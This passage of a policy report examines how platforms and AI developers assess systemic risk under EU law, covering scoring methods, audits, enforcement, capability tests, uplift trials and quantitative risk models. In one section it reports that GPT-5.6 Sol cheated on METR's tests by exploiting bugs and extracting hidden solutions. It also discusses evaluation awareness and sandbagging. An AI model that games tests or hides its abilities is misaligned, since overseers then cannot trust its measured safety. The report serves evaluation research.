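|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 100 × 1/100 = 1 |
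| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 100,000 × 1/1,000 = 100 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 6 | 100 × 1/10 = 10 |

A and B have the same score, although A's expected harm is ten times B's. The error is worse for C and D, because D scores higher although C's expected harm is ten times D's. A company that started with the highest score would deal with D before C. The scoring puts the rare disaster too low, which is a serious fault in a method for finding systemic risks.

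If each level is ten times the one below it, the company should add the scores. A then gets 5, B gets 4, C gets 6 and D gets 5, which matches the expected harms. If the levels rise in equal steps, such as 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 people, the company should multiply the scores. It therefore has to decide what each level stands for before it can choose between the two rules.

The same question affects X's residual ratings. Controls that X calls "defined" lowered one risk from medium to low and another from high to medium. If one level is a tenfold change, X is in effect claiming that its controls prevent 90% of the harm. If a level is a doubling, the claim is 50%. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* found that X does not disclose the thresholds or criteria behind its tiers, and that TikTok gave its residual risk for fundamental rights as "Medium" without any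 substantive information on how it had reached that result. (ECNL is the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society organisation in The Hague.)

X warns that its scores should be read "in context and not in isolation". This is fair for a tool a company uses to set its own priorities, but it also means the scores are a poor basis for comparing companies.

### What the auditors could check

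To catch such problems, auditors need a standard to audit against. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that the Commission's regulation on DSA audits recommends no standard definitions, methods or datasets, and that each auditor in the first round largely took its own approach.

Some of the DSA's duties are easier to audit than risk assessment. For example, a platform must let users complain about moderation decisions, and an auditor can check what happened to a sample of complaints. KPMG, an audit firm that compared the audit reports for 2024/25, found that duties on content moderation received the most negative opinions, especially those on complaint handling, on priority treatment for expert organisations that flag illegal content, and on action against repeat offenders. This may be only because auditors can fail a complaints system on the evidence but have no agreed standard by which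 to fail a risk score of "medium". The finding therefore doesn't show that platforms are better at assessing risk than at handling complaints.

An auditor of a risk assessment can confirm that the company covered all four groups of risks, followed its own method and kept the documents, but confirming that a safeguard works is much harder. TikTok's first assessment highlighted a tool that lets teenagers and parents set a daily limit on screen time. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, neither the assessment nor the audit addressed whether the tool was effective, while documents released in American lawsuits show that TikTok's own staff expected it to do little to reduce harmful use by minors.

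### What outside reviewers found

The Knight-Georgetown Institute reviewed the reports that 19 platforms and search engines published in late 2024. It considered them an important step towards transparency, since no major platform had reported on such risks in the EU before. Its main criticism was that the companies wrote mostly about what users post and much less about how the service works. Snap devoted seven pages to physical and mental well-being but did not consider whether disappearing messages, a map of friends' locations or a feature that suggested adults to minors as contacts could add to the risk. YouTube considered whether its design could make children behave like addicts, but did not say whether its time-management tools helped.

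ECNL followed Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube through three rounds of risk assessments, from 2023 to 2025, focusing on fundamental rights. It found the later reports better organised and easier to read, and by the third round every platform except YouTube had a separate section on fundamental rights. But ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content. None of the reports covered all the rights in the EU's Charter, and the companies tended to choose the most visible or least contested ones.

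Some of ECNL's best evidence comes from the companies' other reports. In the first half of 2025, users complained about 483,750 of YouTube's moderation decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51%. TikTok received some 3 million complaints and restored about 1.3 million posts, or 43%, yet reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. ECNL criticises both companies for not discussing these reversals in their risk assessments.

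The two TikTok figures can both be true. A platform that removes 100 million posts with 98% accuracy still makes 2 million mistakes. People whose posts were wrongly removed are the most likely to complain, so 3 million complaints could easily include 1.3 million of those mistakes. A high reversal rate is therefore weak evidence about overall accuracy. But wrongly removing 1.3 million posts in six months suppresses a lot of speech, and a risk assessment is the obvious place to explain it.

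X's estimate that its labels are about 99% accurate deserves more scepticism. X reduces the reach of some posts by labelling them. Users appealed about 2% of these labels, and X based its estimate on having overturned 1% of those appealed. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that means 200 appeals and two corrections. Nobody appealed the other 9,800 labels, so the appeals provide no evidence on whether those labels were correct. The appeals also do not show how many unlabelled posts should have had a label.

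Figures for the whole EU can also hide large differences between countries. ECNL notes that X had no moderators for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. If a platform's controls work well in French but hardly at all in Maltese, a single control rating for the EU will mostly reflect how well they work in French.

In *From First to Second Iteration*, Liberties and EPD (2026) re-examined the risks for elections and civic discourse a year after their first review. They rated Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X on four questions, including whether a reader could judge if the safeguards worked. On a scale from "very weak" to "very strong", no company scored above "limited", the middle level, on any question. On the effectiveness of safeguards, Meta scored "very weak" and the other four "weak". The companies listed many measures but published no starting values, measurable results or comparison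 with what would have happened without them.

The review also found that the companies still blamed "bad actors" for most risks and paid little attention to how their own ranking systems determine what people see. It credited X with acknowledging a broader set of risks than its competitors did. Liberties and EPD published the questions they asked but no rule for turning the answers into ratings of "weak" or "limited", so another team might have rated some companies differently. But any reader can confirm that the companies' assessments lack starting values and measured results, and ECNL independently reached much the same conclusion.

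*De-Risking Social Media Monetisation*, a narrower review by What To Fix, examined how seven platforms assessed the risks of paying people for popular content. It also found their third-round assessments inadequate, even though the platforms had launched or retired several such payment features during the year.

The companies may have better evidence than they publish. *Measuring Risk I*, a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), compares what Meta and TikTok told the EU with evidence from US lawsuits, and identifies critical gaps in how they describe their risks and safeguards. In a second report, KGI found that Snap and YouTube can measure risks and test safeguards internally, but their public assessments contain little evidence that the safeguards reach users or work. Lawyers choose documents that help their case, so the lawsuit evidence is probably not a fair sample of what a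 company knows. But it suggests that missing data only partly explain why the assessments contain so few measurements.

### The Board's overview

The DSA requires the European Board for Digital Services to report each year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on the best ways to reduce them. The Board would be the natural candidate to turn the companies' separate assessments into a common base.

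Watolla concluded that the Board's first report, published in November 2025, was mostly a summary. It followed the DSA's list of risks and did not examine which were more common or how they differed between countries. It described the companies' sources in detail but often left unclear which evidence supported which claim. It also listed safeguards without assessing whether they worked.

Watolla's criticism that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing, because the sentence Watolla quotes from the report as proof seems to mean the opposite. It states that the report does *not* present an overview of materialised risks.

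The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second report on 1 July 2026, covering 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board now groups some safeguards by type of service, in separate sections for social media, marketplaces, pornographic sites and search engines, much as Watolla recommended in April. But it again declines to call any practice "best" or "good", and warns companies not to treat the report as guidance on how to comply with Articles 34 and 35.

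Liberties and EPD think this caution has a cost. If regulators publish no standard, companies may conclude that small improvements in procedure are enough.

### The case for patience

Nobody had done such assessments before, so the first ones were likely to be uneven. This is partly why the DSA leaves the method open, and even Liberties and EPD accept that a rigid format could have hidden problems in the first round. In 2023 the Commission knew less about how TikTok or Amazon worked internally than the companies did. Marketplaces, video apps and search engines also differ so much that a single form might suit none of them.

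The Board intends to identify best practices in future editions, as evidence accumulates. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that the platforms do not publish, but the rules for these requests took effect only in October 2025. These researchers may eventually supply the measurements that the companies' reports lack.

ECNL doubts that data access will solve the problem, because few civil-society groups have the skills to analyse the data and platforms can make access difficult or refuse it. It wants the Commission to specify which data platforms must disclose, and thinks real improvement is unlikely until the Commission does so.

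Three rounds are not many, but the pattern so far supports ECNL's view. The reports have become more alike in their headings and vocabulary, but each company still uses its own scales and evidence. The Basel Committee also revised its method for scoring banks several times, but every large bank filled in the same form, so the committee could use each year's figures to find faults in it. When a platform refines its own method, the change does not make other platforms' results easier to interpret.

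### How the Commission has enforced Articles 34 and 35

By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information under the DSA, 15 of which led to investigations. Systemic risk was the most common subject. The first DSA fine was for other violations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that another case ended without a ruling on systemic risk when TikTok made binding commitments on advertising. The investigation into TikTok's protection of minors continued.

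Several cases do rest on Articles 34 and 35. In the three below, the Commission reached preliminary findings, which a company can contest before any final decision.

In June 2025, the Commission found that AliExpress had underestimated the risk of illegal products on its marketplace. Its evidence was about how AliExpress ran its controls: the company put too few resources into moderation, did not properly enforce its penalties against traders who repeatedly broke the rules, and had moderation systems that dishonest traders could manipulate.

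In July 2025, the Commission relied on a mystery shopping exercise that found Temu's customers were very likely to come across products that broke EU rules, including baby toys and small electronics. It also objected that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of data about its own marketplace.

In February 2026, the Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could harm users. It pointed to scientific research on compulsive behaviour and to indicators that TikTok had disregarded, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. ECNL cites this case to support its view that platforms' risk assessments have serious gaps in method and evidence.

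The Commission did not need to quantify the risk in any of these cases. Article 34 requires a company to assess its risks "diligently", so the Commission can establish a breach by pointing to relevant evidence that the company ignored. This is a practical way to enforce the duty without an agreed measure, but it works better for some risks than others. Mystery shopping comes close to a real measurement, because a second team could buy from the same categories and compare the share of unsafe goods. Night-time use of TikTok is an indicator of compulsive use, but it does not measure the resulting harm.

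Risks to elections are even harder to measure. After Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok. According to EFF, the American digital-rights group, the investigation concerns TikTok's recommendation systems, the risk that organised groups manipulate them, and its policies on political advertising. TikTok had devoted eight pages of its risk assessment to elections and civic discourse. The Commission can examine whether TikTok took reasonable precautions, but it cannot determine how many votes the videos changed.

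Article 35 is also harder to enforce than Article 34 without a measure of risk. Under Article 34, the Commission can show that a company overlooked something just by identifying what it missed. To decide whether a safeguard is "proportionate and effective" under Article 35, the Commission has to compare the harm with and without the safeguard, and the published assessments seldom allow this.

For minors, the Commission has partly worked around the lack of a common method by using guidelines as a benchmark. It issued them in July 2025 for a separate duty, in Article 28, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Under the guidelines, platforms should not, among other things, rely on users to declare their own age or suggest adults to children as contacts. When the Commission opened an investigation of Snapchat in March 2026, it drew on Snapchat's risk assessments from 2023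 to 2025 and used the guidelines as a benchmark, according to the news site EU Reporter. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* describes a preliminary finding against TikTok that applies the same guidelines. Under them, when minors have public accounts, only users they have accepted should be able to see their content by default.

An investigator can check such a rule by opening a test account for an imaginary 14-year-old and looking at the settings, and a second investigator will see the same settings. But finding out whether stricter settings reduce bullying or unwanted contact would require the before-and-after figures that reviewers have been asking the platforms to publish.

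## From capability tests to a judgement of risk

A platform assessing its risks can look at what its users have already done, but the developer of a frontier model has to assess the model before release, when there is little record of use. Most of the evidence therefore comes from tests. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to get from those tests to a decision.

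The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

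### The steps from a list of risks to a release

The Code sets the order of the steps and specifies a good deal about how to run tests. But it usually requires only that the methods that most affect the result be "at least state-of-the-art".

| Step | What the Code prescribes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Four specified risks, plus a search for others among five broad types | How many scenarios to write, and in how much detail |
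| Gather information | Evidence that does not come from the model itself | Which methods to use, from web searches to expert panels |
| Run evaluations | Valid, reproducible tests that bring out the model's full abilities; outside evaluators in most cases | Which state-of-the-art tests to run |
| Model the risk | An account of how the model could lead to the harm, built on the scenarios | Which state-of-the-art method to use |
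| Estimate the risk | Both probability and severity | Which state-of-the-art method to use, and whether to give numbers or words |
| Compare with acceptance criteria | For the four specified risks, measurable tiers based on capability, at least one of them not yet reached; a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Decide | No release unless the risk is acceptable | The judgement that it is acceptable |

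For example, a developer must assess whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, because biological weapons are on the Code's list. It writes a scenario in which a person with some training in biology uses the model to plan and correct laboratory work. It then gathers facts that do not depend on the model, such as how many people already have the necessary skills and what help rival models give.

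The evaluations could include written questions on virology, a task such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, attempts by experts to get dangerous answers, and a study comparing people with and without access to the model. The Code mentions all these types of test but doesn't require any particular one.

The Code's rules on how to run the tests are much stricter. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they need enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. They must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would. The developer must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

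Next, the developer works out where in the scenario the model would help the attacker and what would still stop them. It estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A grid entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high" is enough under the Code.

The developer then compares the result with tiers it defined itself. One tier might be for models that give useful help to novices, and a higher one for models that help experts create new threats. The developer has to leave a margin for error, for instance in case the tests missed some of the model's abilities. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again. If it goes ahead, its report to the AI Office must justify the decision and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

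In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High" in biological and chemical risk under its own framework, and judged that its safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently. "High" here is a level of capability, not an estimate of how probable OpenAI thinks an attack is, with or without the safeguards.

### What counts as the state of the art

The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risks. A developer therefore has to do better than the methods its competitors accept, but the glossary doesn't identify any that would qualify.

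A vague standard like this can work for laboratory equipment or aircraft parts because engineers mostly agree on what good practice is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no such agreement about how to model the risks of AI. METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, ran into the same difficulty when it drafted an example of a developer's framework under the Code. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) warns that METR does not believe the example is state-of-the-art.

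It makes sense for the Code to be vague, because many tests specified in July 2025 would probably be too easy for today's models. But the vagueness also means that when two developers choose different methods and reach different conclusions about similar models, the AI Office has no reference method to compare theirs with.

### From a passed test to a higher risk

Imagine that the new model answers 90% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, and that the developer's previous model answered 50%. The new model looks more dangerous. To conclude that a biological attack has become more likely, though, the developer has to assume all of the following:

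1. The score reflects skill, and the model did not simply learn the answers during training.
2. The questions cover something an attacker would otherwise get wrong.
3. The attacker could not get equally good help from a textbook, a search engine or another model.
4. A person can turn the model's written advice into successful laboratory work.
5. Someone who wants to cause harm gets access to the model and gets past its safeguards.

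The same rise in test scores could go with a doubling of the risk or with almost no change, depending on how skilled the attacker is assumed to be without the model. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of planning the work correctly and, after that, a 5% chance of carrying it out. The chance of doing both is 2%. If the model raises the chance of correct planning to 80%, the chance of success doubles to 4%. But if the attacker already had a 90% chance of planning correctly, the chance of success was 4.5%, and even perfect advice on planning could raise it only to 5%.

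Inferring a low risk from a failed test takes fewer assumptions than inferring a high risk from a passed one. A model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to be much help in producing one, whoever the attacker is. The developer still has to assume that the testers brought out everything the model can do, and that the model could not help in ways the test did not cover.

Hacker and colleagues report the related criticism that the AI Act assesses risk at the level of the model, although many harms arise in the products built on it. The Code partly meets this objection by requiring testers to give the model the kind of tools it is likely to have in use, such as a web browser. But testers cannot anticipate every product that other companies will build.

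### METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where the length is the time a person needs. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. It fits a curve to the results, which can take the form

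$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and β describes how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50%.

METR (2026) detected cheating more often in tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same software. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Tabbit (2026) lists a third treatment of the cheating, which gave 71 hours.

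The statistical uncertainty was also very large. The 95% interval ran from 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate, and from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work) for the middle one.

The results vary so widely partly because the longest tasks take a person about a day, so any horizon far beyond that is an extrapolation. If β is 0.6, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds at 55% of eight-hour tasks, one with a horizon of 71 hours at 79%, and one with a horizon of 270 hours at 89%. The last two horizons differ nearly fourfold, but the success rates differ by only ten percentage points, so reclassifying a modest number of runs can change the estimate several-fold.

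METR considers none of the three values reliable, according to The Decoder. Which value would be most relevant also depends on the purpose of the assessment. A company that wants working software would count a stolen answer as a failure. But the cheating runs may be the most informative part of the test for someone assessing the risk of cyberattacks, because the ability to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system is close to what they are worried about. These runs are also relevant to loss of control, because the model broke the rules it had been given.

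None of these figures measures risk. A time horizon describes how a model performs on software tasks with a clear right answer. It doesn't cover who will use the model, what they will attack or how much damage would follow, and it has no direct bearing on biological weapons.

OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the test before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Under the Code, an evaluator is independent only if it reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. OpenAI's approval may have affected only confidential details, but outside readers cannot check this.

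### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules a player must discover by trial and error. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* was published in September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model retains from earlier in the game.

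Both scores can be correct. The first is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because every model gets the same software. The second is a better guide to what Astra can do with tools made for it. The Code's rules on testing support using the second, since they require testers to match how people are expected to use the model. An assessor with only the first score would have thought that Astra was well short of mastering the puzzles.

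Neither number measures risk, because solving a puzzle does no harm in itself. The ability to work out unfamiliar rules might help a model navigate a stranger's computer network, but an assessor would need a different test to show this.

### How a test can miss what a model can do

The gap between Astra's two scores is an example of *under-elicitation*, in which testers fail to bring out an ability the model has. They may give it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. The Code lists several remedies, including using more computation during the test and training the model further for the task. Testers can never prove that they have found every ability, so the Code also treats under-elicitation as a reason for a safety margin.

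*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5, and people reached 0.92. This shows that models could often recognise tests in 2025, but not that they behaved differently as a result.

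If models do behave differently when tested, a safety test can be badly wrong. A model might refuse every dangerous request that looks like a test, then help a user who presents one as ordinary work. It might also perform below its real ability when a high score would lead to restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code requires developers to use techniques that minimise this, but again does not name one that is sufficient.

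A test reaches *saturation* when models do so well on it that it cannot measure further improvement. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the highest estimate was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. The same tasks might therefore fail to show an improvement even if next year's model were twice as capable.

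These problems can bias a result in different directions. Under-elicitation and sandbagging make a model look less capable than it is, while having seen the questions during training makes it look more capable. Evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is. An assessor cannot add a fixed correction to the score without knowing which of these has happened.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

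*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) directly tested whether people can turn a model's advice into laboratory work. The study randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use language models and a group that had to rely on the internet without them. Both groups attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

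In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the whole process, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. By this measure the models did not help, even though models of that period already did well on written biology tests.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rate runs from about 9 percentage points lower with a model to 6 points higher. If language models had doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten.

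The group with language models had the higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the evidence is compatible with a small disadvantage, no effect, or substantial help.

The trial measured *uplift*, the extra ability a person gains from the model, which is much closer to risk than a test score. It still did not measure risk, because the participants were not trying to hurt anyone and had no safeguards or police to avoid. They were also novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less than they did. The largest limitation is that the models were from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about the more capable models of late 2026.

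The most useful lesson for an assessor probably concerns the fourth assumption in the list above. A lack of practical laboratory skill was a serious obstacle for nearly everyone in both groups, and written answers did not remove it. A developer that relied on a virology quiz alone would not have discovered this.

### How the EuroSafeAI index builds its grades

Developers choose their own tests, so outsiders have tried to run the same tests on many models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which grades 18 models from nine companies on the Code's four specified risks. It uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks). The companies include Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are not on the Code's list of signatories.

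The index tests a model on several versions of each item. The grade excludes the original wording because the model may have seen it in training. It includes four altered versions: one reworded, one in a more formal or casual tone, one with the request framed differently, and one that prompts the model to reconsider its answer. A fifth places the request in a realistic work setting, with instructions and invented documents. Fixed rules or two other language models then score each response, and a higher score means safer behaviour.

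Users can view the results as an average of all the scored versions or as a worst case, which keeps only the lowest score for each item. Across the 18 models, the worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 88 on average and 73 in the worst case, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 72 and 36.

Some of this drop is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time, and whether it refuses one version has no bearing on the others. The chance that it refuses all five versions is

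$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

so its score falls by 31 points although it has no particular weakness for any one wording. The worst-case view is still a fair picture of what a patient attacker could achieve, since attackers can also try five times. But its results depend on the number of versions, so a score from five versions cannot be compared with a score from ten.

The grade for each risk is the plain average of its benchmark scores, and the overall grade is the plain average of the four risk grades. Only two benchmarks count towards the grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HarmBench contains direct requests to carry out chemical or biological harm, and SOSBench contains requests for help specific enough to be useful. The table gives worst-case scores for five of the companies.

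| Company | HarmBench | SOSBench | Weapons score and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 94.4 | 77.0 | 85.7 (A-) |
| OpenAI | 96.2 | 68.6 | 82.4 (A-) |
| xAI | 95.5 | 35.4 | 65.4 (B-) |
| Google | 97.2 | 24.6 | 60.9 (B-) |
| Mistral | 18.8 | 0.0 | 9.4 (F) |

The first four companies all score close to the maximum on HarmBench, so it hardly separates them. Google has the highest HarmBench score in the table and the second-lowest SOSBench score. If SOSBench alone counted, Google's grade for weapons would be D- instead of B-. Neither way of grading is obviously wrong, but a reader who sees only the letter would not know how much it depends on the choice of benchmarks.

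### What the grades can support

The weapons grade measures how often a model refuses to help, not how much help it could give. A third benchmark, WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge, but Emmerson and colleagues leave it out of the grade and show it only as background. Every company scored below 10 on it, meaning that its models correctly answered at least one version of more than 90% of the questions. That figure is less alarming than it seems, because if each question has four possible answers, five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

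Refusal and ability are both relevant to risk, so the index lets users combine them. With *s* for the safety score, *c* for a general measure of capability and *w* for the weight that the user gives to capability, the combined score is

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}.$$

Suppose a capable model has a safety score of 81 and a capability score of 51, and a weaker model has scores of 64 and 19. When *w*, the weight on capability, is 0, the capable model leads by 81 to 64. When *w* is 0.5, the weaker model leads by 72 to 63. The index leaves the choice of weight to the user, who has no evidence to base it on. The capability score is also general, and a model could be excellent at programming without knowing much about viruses.

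The other grades rest on uneven evidence. The grade for loss of control comes from a single benchmark of forced-choice questions, such as whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. OpenAI's models received a B-. The cheating that METR observed in GPT-5.6 Sol does not affect that grade, although a model's behaviour is arguably better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire. The grade for harmful manipulation averages eleven tests. In one, the model has to name a country's role models, and in another it has to notice that a quotation has the wrong author. Inferring a risk of election manipulation from such tests requires a long argument.

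Emmerson and colleagues checked parts of their method. In a sample of 95 responses, the two language models used for scoring agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. A human judge found that 83% of the altered requests still tested the same harm as the original, but only 67% of those for manipulation did. The scoring models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best grades. The agreement with human raters makes serious bias towards these companies less likely, but a larger sample would be stronger evidence.

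The index is good evidence that some companies' models comply with harmful requests more often than others when the wording changes. The gap between Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 and Mistral's 17.9 is too large to be an artefact of the scoring. The data and code are public, so another team can repeat the tests or use different benchmarks, which no one can do with the risk ratings of the large platforms.

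The index cannot show that one company poses half as much systemic risk as another, because nobody knows how a point on its scale relates to the probability or severity of harm. Emmerson and colleagues state that it is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance. Readers may miss these limits. In the researchers' survey of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

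### The case for capability tests as early warnings

Most of these problems arise when someone treats a test score as a measure of how large a risk is. Tests are more useful for deciding when to look more closely, just as a rapid rise in a reservoir is a good reason to inspect the dam.

The Code uses tests in this way too. During development, developers run quick automated tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. If the results change, they carry out a deeper assessment. A model that scores no higher than one already accepted as safe, and has no other worrying differences, can skip some of the later steps, including testing by outsiders. This saves effort, but it works only while more capable models still score higher on the test. Two models that both score 97% on a saturated benchmark may have very different capabilities.

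It is also reasonable to act on a test result that is much too weak to prove that the risk is high, because a missed warning can do more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm about biological weapons might lead a developer to spend several weeks on extra testing and refuse some requests from legitimate biologists, whereas a missed warning could contribute to deaths.

However, a risk level is of little use if every new model is assigned to it. OpenAI treated even Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, as High in biological and chemical risk, so this level no longer separates Luna from OpenAI's most capable new model. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, which helps if developers have a test that could show when a model reaches it.

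Trials with people give better evidence of uplift than written questions do, but they are slower. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. By then, developers had released newer models. The 20 business days that the Code suggests for most evaluations would not have been enough for this trial. A developer can run a set of written questions on every version of a model during training and use the results to decide which versions to test in a trial with people.

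## Estimating the probability and size of harm

The Code of Practice requires developers to estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and a test score provides neither figure. Several research groups are trying to calculate both, largely with tools that nuclear engineers developed to judge reactor safety when there had been very few accidents to learn from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this kind of modelling as still "nascent" for AI compared with other safety-critical sectors.

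### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. The engineers could not estimate this chance by counting reactor disasters, so they broke a disaster down into smaller failures that were easier to observe, such as a pump failing to start.

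A *fault tree* begins with the unwanted result and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if the main pump and the backup pump both fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If the reactor instead needs both pumps to stay cool, the chance of losing cooling is about 1 in 50.

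An *event tree* begins with a fault and works forwards. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the building around the reactor then fails to contain the radiation 1 time in 10. The yearly chance of a release is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The real study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers appointed by the Commission concluded in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American commercial plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years by then, and if the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt in 400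 reactor-years was only about 2%. One accident can't prove such an estimate wrong. But the study's account of the sources of risk held up better than its estimate, because it had warned that small leaks and human error contributed heavily, and both played a part at Three Mile Island.

Fault trees and event trees depend on the assumption that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. If nobody thinks of a failure, it is left out of the tree, which in effect gives it a probability of zero. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption a poor fit for AI. A reactor has a known set of pipes and pumps, whereas people can use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered, and its errors can look like correct answers.

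### Multiplying attackers, attempts, success and damage

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted the nuclear approach to the misuse of AI. They don't try to list everything that could go wrong. They choose a limited number of scenarios and calculate the expected harm from each:

$$\text{harm per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

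They calculate the risk twice, once assuming that attackers get no useful help from AI and once assuming that they have that help. The difference is the risk that AI adds. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 2 | 0.10 | $1 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 150 | 3 | 0.18 | $1 million | $81 million |

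None of the factors doubles, but the total quadruples because the increases multiply (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.8 = 4.05). Errors multiply too. Suppose the success rate of 0.18 comes from two steps, breaking in (0.6) and then stealing the data (0.3). If an expert thinks the chance of breaking in is 0.4, the success rate falls to 0.12 and the total falls by a third, to $54 million. Two well-informed people could easily disagree that much about one step.

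### A baseline for ransomware

The same team applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on other states. The team chose them by classifying attacks by attacker, target and type, then favouring combinations that were realistic, had happened often and seemed likely to become worse with AI. They measured all harm in dollars, which leaves out deaths and psychological harm unless someone assigns them a dollar value.

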